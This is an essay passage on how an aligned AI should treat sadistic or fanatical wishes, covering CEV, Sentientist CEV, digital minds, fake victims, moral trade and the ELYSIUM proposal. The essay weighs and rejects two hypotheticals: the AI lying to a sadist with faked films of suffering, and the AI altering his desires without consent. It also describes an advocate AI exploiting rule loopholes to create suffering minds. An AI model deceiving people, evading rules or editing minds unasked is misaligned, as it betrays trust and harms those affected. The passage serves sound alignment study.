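We could let the person affected by a wish decide whether it counts. Yudkowsky similarly advises acting on our guesses about what a friend would want only as far as the friend would readily agree, because he thinks people are too keen to interfere with others "for their own good". On this version of the rule, the inquisitor's wish counts only if Victor approves.

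But the AI would then also ignore a mother's wish to vaccinate her screaming three-year-old. It could avoid this by asking what the child would approve of if he knew more. But then it would have to ask the same question about Victor. If Victor would come to share the inquisitor's faith on reflection, he would approve of his ten years of pain, even though the actual Victor would be begging for it to stop.

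A safer rule may be that a wish for someone to suffer severely never counts as concern for them unless they agree to the suffering now. This rule would need exceptions, such as painful treatment for a patient left unconscious by an accident. Still, a short list of medical exceptions seems much less dangerous than leaving open what is good for heretics.

A wish can also harm someone it doesn't mention. A fanatic may say he has no preference about Victor and only wants the universe to be just. If he thinks justice requires heretics like Victor to suffer, satisfying that wish would hurt Victor as much as satisfying a personal grudge. The AI therefore has to consider what the wish would do to Victor as well as how it is worded.

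### Minds that don't exist yet

Cederborg applies his rule to each individual in the set of people the AI serves. If that set is everyone alive when the AI starts, it excludes any mind created later. The rule would still block the 10^15 minds in the lesser punishment, because the fanatics want them as a way to hurt existing heretics. But it wouldn't block someone who just wants to create people and torture them, because that person has no preference about anyone in the set. So the rule doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's 2004 worry that most voters would allow this because they would lose nothing by it.

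One possible solution is to count the victims' wishes too. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes Sentientist CEV, which would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, meaning all beings that can have good or bad experiences. It would include animals and any future digital minds, even if it is uncertain whether they feel anything, unless the chance that they do is negligible.

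Yudkowsky argues on Arbital against including animals directly. He reasons that if animals matter, our extrapolated selves will realise this and protect them, and if they don't, including them would build a mistake into the AI. Extrapolated animals might also want very strange things, such as to rule as god-emperors over other suffering animals. People who don't care about animals might reasonably object to giving them a share from the start, when those who do care could use some of their own influence to protect them.

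Moret answers by imagining a CEV that extrapolates only men's wishes. Women's interests would then count only as far as men cared about them on reflection. Men might care a great deal, but nobody would accept the arrangement for that reason. He thinks animals have even more reason to object, given how humans have treated them so far.

He thinks digital minds are especially likely to be victims. They may be easy to copy and unable to resist or escape, and people may doubt that they suffer at all. One danger he lists is that people will create suffering simulations for entertainment or to satisfy sadistic preferences.

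In Moret's proposal, the AI always acts on the extrapolated wishes of the beings that exist at that moment, and it includes each new mind as soon as that mind exists. He rejects the simpler idea of serving whoever will exist after the AI has acted, because the AI could then fill the universe with minds that want something very easy to provide. Under his proposal, existing beings decide which minds to create, knowing that the newcomers will have a say afterwards.

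If somebody created a trillion minds to torture, a trillion victims would object as strongly as anyone can. Moret concludes that the AI would almost certainly stop the suffering, and that it would almost certainly never cause or allow suffering on an astronomical scale. The same reasoning answers the worry that extrapolated lions would vote for more hunting, since their prey would vote against it. Lions also presumably want meat rather than suffering, so an AI could feed them without any prey.

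This protection comes late, though, because a mind has no say until it exists. A digital mind that runs fast enough could live through years of torment in a few seconds. A sadist could delete each victim before its wishes changed anything, and then create another.

Cederborg's rule could fill this gap if it covered possible minds as well as existing ones. A mind that doesn't exist yet can't approve of anything, so the AI would count a wish about it only if that wish was concern for its well-being. The AI would then count the wishes of most people who want children, but not a wish to create victims.

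Including more beings doesn't fix the random-dictator baseline either. Suppose 1 per cent of humanity, or 80 million people, want hell for everyone else, and 100 billion animals join the parliament. The share who want hell falls to about 0.07 per cent, which is well below the threshold when H is 100 but well above it when H is 10,000. A fanatic who won the lottery could also create trillions of new fanatics to outvote everyone else from then on.

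Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to build Sentientist CEV, even though he thinks it would be better than ordinary CEV if it worked. An AI that values digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then fail to recognise that they were suffering. A sign error could make it pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wants. Some of these accidents would be less likely or less terrible if the AI valued fewer kinds of minds. The attempt could also provoke a backlash from people who want the AI to serve only humans, which could leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried.

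## Could sadists be satisfied without real victims?

Suppose an AI protects Victor and any mind that someone might create to replace him. Sam still wants a victim, and the AI has far more wealth and skill than it needs to keep people safe. It could try to satisfy him with a fake victim, a lie, a payment or a world of his own, or it could remove his desire for a victim. Any of these might fail because somebody suffers, or because Sam still doesn't get what he wants. They might also give other people a reason to become cruel or pretend to be.

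### A victim that feels nothing

The AI could give Sam a simulated Victor who begs and screams but feels no more than a character in a video game. This is a good substitute if the sadist only wants the thrill. The simulation would cost almost nothing and anyone could have one, so nobody would gain by pretending to be a sadist.

A fake victim won't satisfy Sam if Sam wants real suffering and knows the victim is fake. It may also disappoint some people who want only the pleasure, since Chester and colleagues found that the pleasure depended on believing that the target had suffered. But people cry over characters in novels, so belief may matter less if the fake is vivid enough.

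Using fake victims might also strengthen Sam's wish for real ones. Psychologists still disagree about whether violent video games make players more aggressive, and nobody has tested anything as realistic as an AI could make. A stronger wish would do little harm while the AI protected everyone, but it would matter a great deal if that protection failed.

Victor might object as well. People whose faces appear in fake pornography often feel violated, although nobody has touched them. The AI could give the fake a stranger's face, but someone who hates Victor in particular would find that a poor substitute.

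### Lem's miniature kingdom

In *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*, the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem described a fake that was too good. The inventor Trurl meets Excelsius, a cruel king whose subjects overthrew him and left him alone on an asteroid. He wants revenge and his throne back. Trurl won't put real people in the king's power again, so he builds him a tiny kingdom in a glass-topped box three feet long. It has towns, armies and a few traitors, and the king can turn knobs to start wars or collect taxes.

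Trurl goes home proud of himself, but his friend Klapaucius is horrified. Trurl protests that the subjects are only a model, made of electrons he arranged himself. Klapaucius answers that he and Trurl are also nothing but electrons, and challenges him to prove that the subjects don't feel. Trurl admits that he can't. He had to rule out any such proof before he started building, because otherwise the king would eventually have noticed that he was ruling puppets.

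The same problem would arise with Sam. If he is happy with an obvious puppet, the AI can safely give him one. But if he keeps asking for more realism, until the fake shows no sign that its pain isn't real, the AI has less and less reason to believe that it isn't suffering.

Klapaucius goes too far when he says that anyone who behaves like a sufferer is one. An actress playing a dying queen behaves like a sufferer without being in agony. An AI could perhaps act out Victor's agony in the same way, without creating anyone who feels it. Sam couldn't tell by watching, though someone who understood the machinery might. If Sam asked that person and was honestly told that nobody was suffering, he would be disappointed again.

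A mistake could create an enormous number of victims, and each could suffer for a long time. In Lem's story, a year in the box takes barely a minute outside. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times as fast as people. At a thousand times human speed, three hours of Sam's evening would last 125 days for his victim. Software is also easy to copy. If a million sadists use the same program, a 1 per cent chance that it feels pain is a 1 per cent chance of a million victims.

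### Can anyone tell which machines feel?

Researchers can't yet prove whether a machine feels pain. They can check a test of human consciousness against what people report, and they can compare animals with people because of their shared biology. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that such comparisons are weaker for AI, and that there is no confirmed case of a conscious AI to check a test against.

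Asking the machine whether it suffers doesn't help much either. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) explains that developers train current systems to imitate what people say, including about their feelings, so a system that reports pain may just be playing a role. Even a system's builders may not know whether it feels anything. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), a team investigating how AI could have conscious states concludes that it must rely on indirect evidence to tell whether its own system has them.

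Looking at how a system works may be better. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues drew up fourteen indicators of consciousness based on several scientific theories. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) uses them to work out what protection an AI should have when nobody knows whether it is conscious. The indicators rely on the assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the machine is made of. Some scientists and philosophers think instead that consciousness depends on features of living things that computation can't provide. If they are right, no current AI is conscious, however many indicators it has.

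People who start from the same theory can also disagree. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) notes that two serious analyses of one theory reach opposite conclusions about current AI. For example, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents built on language models may already meet the conditions of global workspace theory.

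*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines evidence from many theories and perspectives. Overall, the evidence counts against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. The evidence against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, being conscious is much stronger.

This helps with fake victims because the AI decides how to build them. A puppet with recorded screams almost certainly feels nothing. Using a working copy of Victor's brain would be reckless, since it would do the same computations as the real one. A language model playing Victor is somewhere in between. The AI could therefore choose to offer only very simple fakes, and sadists who wanted more realism would have to go without it.

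### Lying to Sam

The AI could instead tell Sam that Victor is in agony, and show him faked films of it, while Victor lives happily somewhere else. If hedonism is right, this benefits Sam as much as Victor's real agony would, as with Smart's deluded sadist. On a simple desire theory, it doesn't satisfy Sam's desire at all, because he wanted Victor to suffer and Victor isn't suffering.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this issue in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an imaginary experience machine. You float in a tank while the machine gives you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and you believe they are real. Nozick thought we wouldn't plug in for life, because we want to do these things and not just feel as if we were. Sam would presumably refuse for a similar reason.

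But some of our reluctance may come from attachment to the life we already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. Nearly half of those who were told nothing about their real lives said they would stay. After twenty years of faked films, Sam might also prefer to keep the illusion, but to make that choice he would first have to learn that Victor had enjoyed those twenty years.

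If a man dies wrongly believing that his wife loved him, we are sorry that he didn't get what he wanted. It is hard to be sorry that Sam didn't get his wish for Victor to suffer. But the lie may harm Sam in other ways. For example, he might spend years gloating over the films instead of finding something better to do.

Most people would lie to a murderer who asked where his victim was hiding. That lie saves a life, whereas the AI can protect Victor without lying to Sam. It lies only to make Sam happy, which is a much weaker excuse. Sam hasn't agreed to be lied to, and he can't agree to this particular lie without finding out the truth.

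The lie would also be hard to contain. Victor's mother might see the films. Victor would have to hide his new life from Sam, or the AI would have to censor everything Sam saw and heard. Once people knew that the AI lied to sadists, both sadists and everyone else would stop believing it. Victor's mother could never be sure that he was safe, because an AI that can fake his agony can also fake his happiness. This seems a good reason not to lie to Sam, even if he would never find out.

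### Paying Sam to give up his wish

Paying Sam would at least be honest. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes how people with different moral views can make deals that each thinks improve the world. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals and gives about $100 a year to fight poverty, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They make a deal in which each gives up something small for something they care about more. Victoria raises her giving to 1 per cent of her income, which adds several hundred dollars a year, and Paul stops eating meat.

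People who want opposite things can still make deals that benefit both of them. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the campaigns are equally effective, the gifts cancel out. Both of them like the charity Oxfam, so they would do better to give it the $2,000 instead.

This can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Rebecca would think Christopher's $1,000 cancels $500 of hers, leaving her side with the equivalent of $500. She should agree to the deal if she thinks giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better than giving $500 to her campaign, that is, if she values a dollar for Oxfam more than a quarter as much as a dollar for her campaign. The same goes for Christopher.

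Suppose Sam spends $1,000 a year harassing Victor, and Victor spends $1,000 a year on locks and lawyers to stop him. If the two efforts cancel out, both would be better off stopping and keeping the money. Victor could also pay Sam to leave him alone, just as Ord suggests Victoria could pay people to become vegetarians.

But how much Sam can demand for leaving Victor alone depends on what would happen without a deal. If the AI already protects Victor, Sam can't demand anything, because he couldn't hurt Victor anyway. If Victor is unprotected, paying Sam amounts to paying a ransom. (Cruel people could demand so much under the random-dictator baseline because it gave them a chance of creating hell, which they could then agree to give up.) And some sadists would refuse any payment.

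Paying sadists to give up their victims also rewards people for wanting others to suffer. Suppose one person in a thousand is a sadist, or about eight million people, and the AI pays each of them handsomely. If a tenth of everyone else pretends to be a sadist, there will be about 800 million false claims, about 99% of the total. A reliable test for cruelty would catch the liars, but it would also give people a reason to become cruel enough to pass. Parents might even raise their children to hate someone. English kings had a similar problem when they paid Viking raiders to leave, because the payments gave the raiders a reason to come back.

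It is also hard to be sure that a deal changes anything. *Counterfactual Trust* (2014) raises the worry that the other person may not keep their side of a moral trade. Even if they do, they might have done the same without the deal. Paul may have been about to give up meat anyway, and Sam may never have meant to hurt Victor.

The AI could avoid most of these problems by giving everyone the same generous share, whether or not they are sadists. In the earlier example, AGI gave both men 10 and Sam lost 3 because of Victor's relief, so Sam was still better off without special compensation. Sadists who needed more than this would stay dissatisfied, but nobody would gain by joining them.

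### Bargains and threats after AGI

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse analyse moral trade after AGI in "Convergence and Compromise", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They think the gains from such trade could be enormous. Suppose most people want something like our present society without its obvious flaws, and a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, so both would get nearly everything they want. Superintelligent negotiators could find many such deals and write contracts that nobody could break.

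Compromise works best when people want different things, or when the same resources can serve both sides. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings who have plenty of both. Compromise works badly when each side always wants more and wants all resources used in its own very specific way. For example, two groups who each want to devote the universe to worshipping a different god have little to offer each other.

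Compromise therefore suits a sadist who would happily swap Victor's suffering for a galaxy, but not one who wants only suffering.

Trade is probably more useful against indifference than against sadism. If indifferent people would give up little by treating digital minds well, a minority who care about those minds could offer them something in return for doing so, as with animals in the parliament of delegates.

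MacAskill and Moorhouse are much more worried about threats. In their example, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does. She threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would be if Alice had never existed.

A few such threats could ruin an otherwise good future. As with torment, using 1 per cent of all resources to carry out the worst threats would make the future worse than nothing if bad things count 100 times as much as good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think we should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. They add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to people who are more willing to make them.

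Better moral knowledge wouldn't necessarily help. According to a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, blackmail could remain a problem even if there are objective moral truths, because people might not act on them.

Sadists make threats harder to deal with. Alice gains nothing by mistreating the animals once Bob has refused, so she may back down. Sam would enjoy hurting Victor, so everyone has reason to believe his threat. He can also deny making a threat and say he is only offering to give up something he wants.

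Whether Sam is right depends on what he would do if nobody could pay him. He is selling something he values if he would torture Victor anyway, but he is an extortionist if he would do it only to get the money. Other people can't easily tell which is true, and a law that banned extortion but let sincere sadists accept payment would reward sincere cruelty. A ban on torture avoids this problem because it applies whatever Sam's reason is.

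### A separate world for everyone

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would let people who can't live together live apart, by giving each person their own utopia based on their extrapolated volition. An AI advocate would act for each person, and people who want to live together could pool their resources. A few rules would apply everywhere, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using one's utopia as a weapon.

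Roko thinks separation would prevent most conflicts, because people usually fight with those near them and seldom pursue vendettas against people on other continents. This seems right about bar fights and noisy neighbours. But separation wouldn't give Sam what he wants, since Victor would be safe in his own utopia. And a sadist who doesn't care who suffers could create victims in their own utopia.

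In the comments on *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Cederborg describes how an advocate could create such victims even if everyone obeyed every rule. Bob still thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics, and he wants such an AI to build his utopia. Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate may create only minds that enthusiastically agree to exist, and it may not torture them.

So the advocate creates OldSteve, the person Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist, so he agrees enthusiastically. He also suffers horribly, but only because of how his own mind works, so nobody is torturing him. Steve thinks of OldSteve as a version of himself and would be horrified. The advocate can then make many slightly different copies and keep them alive for a very long time.

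The example shows that agreeing to exist means very little when someone has designed you to agree. Roko admitted that there is no neat boundary. He expected many people to want a utopia full of others who rank below them, and the lower-ranked people might accept their position although it isn't the best life for them. He suggested relying on informed consent and a test of how much of a person's life is miserable.

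That test would be better than a ban on torture, because it would protect OldSteve whatever was causing his pain. But it would still require the AI to recognise which minds suffer, and it wouldn't stop Bob's advocate from distressing Steve in other ways, such as by creating a contented version of him who had betrayed everything he believes in.

Roko also proposed a "cosmic block", which would keep Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg replied that Bob would still want any heretics punished, and that his advocate could find Steve through the traces he had left in other people's lives. To prevent this, the AI would have to delete people's memories of every conversation about Steve, which would make it much harder to work out what those people would want if they knew more.

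Roko also proposed letting people stop what happened in someone else's utopia by giving up as many resources as it used, with the resources on both sides destroyed. Cederborg pointed out that this gives great power to people with modest needs. Suppose everyone has one unit of resources. Ten people could together give up nine units to shut down the utopias of nine people they dislike, killing those nine, and then live on a tenth of a unit each. Roko answered that the system should forbid threats. But the ten wouldn't need to threaten anyone, because they would be happy to shut down the utopias without asking for anything.

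Cederborg thinks fixing such loopholes one by one is hopeless, because an advocate far cleverer than the people who wrote the rules would always find another. He prefers his own rule, which would stop any AI from taking on a wish to hurt Steve. He is probably right that this is safer, but it means giving up on satisfying Bob. Bob could still have a utopia with everything else he wanted.

### Changing what Sam wants

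The conflict would also end if Sam stopped wanting Victor to suffer. A drug, therapy or some future change to his brain might achieve this. Such a treatment would protect Victor from Sam, though not from anyone else, and people would have little reason to fake cruelty to get it.

But removing a wish isn't the same as satisfying it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds whose wishes are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. If the AI replaced Sam's hatred of Victor with this wish, he would get what he wanted, but that hardly seems to benefit him. If the treatment helps him, it is more likely because he stops brooding over Victor and has time for better things.

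Some sadists hate their urge and would be glad to lose it. Treating them raises few problems, provided they are free to refuse. Some countries give sex offenders drugs to lower their sex drive, sometimes as a condition of release, and critics doubt that a prisoner can freely agree to this. The AI should therefore not make treatment a condition for Sam to receive things that everyone else gets unconditionally.

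Other sadists would refuse, and telling Sam that a wiser version of himself would agree probably wouldn't change his mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to ignore their more reflective selves if they strongly dislike what those selves suggest. Even good arguments may not help if Sam would need a million years of thought to appreciate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

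The AI could change Sam without his consent, and he would very likely be glad afterwards. But his gladness would do little to show that the change was right, because the AI could make him glad of almost any change. It could also make Victor love being tortured. That would end the conflict and leave both men glad, yet nearly everyone would find it monstrous. We would rather change Sam than Victor because Sam's wish is the one that threatens somebody else.

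Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to someone's mind could destroy their personal identity. Sam would clearly still be the same man if he lost his taste for cruelty as others lose their taste for cigarettes. But if Bob has built his friendships, work and faith around punishing heretics, removing that conviction might leave someone who shares little with him except his memories. Bob might reasonably see this as close to death, even if the resulting person felt fine.

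Lem's inventors run into the same problem when they fly back to rescue the king's subjects. Trurl wants to let them elect just rulers, but Klapaucius reminds him that he built them to be lords and vassals, so he would have to remake them first. Trurl asks where changing structures ends and "tampering with minds" begins, and Klapaucius has no answer. (They arrive to find that the subjects have already escaped and put the king into orbit as their moon.)

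It seems reasonable to treat Sam only if he consents. Forcing treatment on him is hard to justify if the AI can protect Victor without it. It is also dangerous to let anyone decide which wishes to remove from other people's minds. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with a form of schizophrenia and locked them up for treatment. A government that could edit its opponents' wishes could suppress dissent without locking anyone up.

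If the AI never lets Sam hurt Victor, wanting to hurt him can only make Sam miserable, so Sam has a selfish reason to accept treatment. But some people would refuse for reasons we can respect. The father who wants his daughter's killer to suffer might feel that taking a pill to remove that desire would betray her. The AI can protect the killer and still let the father refuse the pill.
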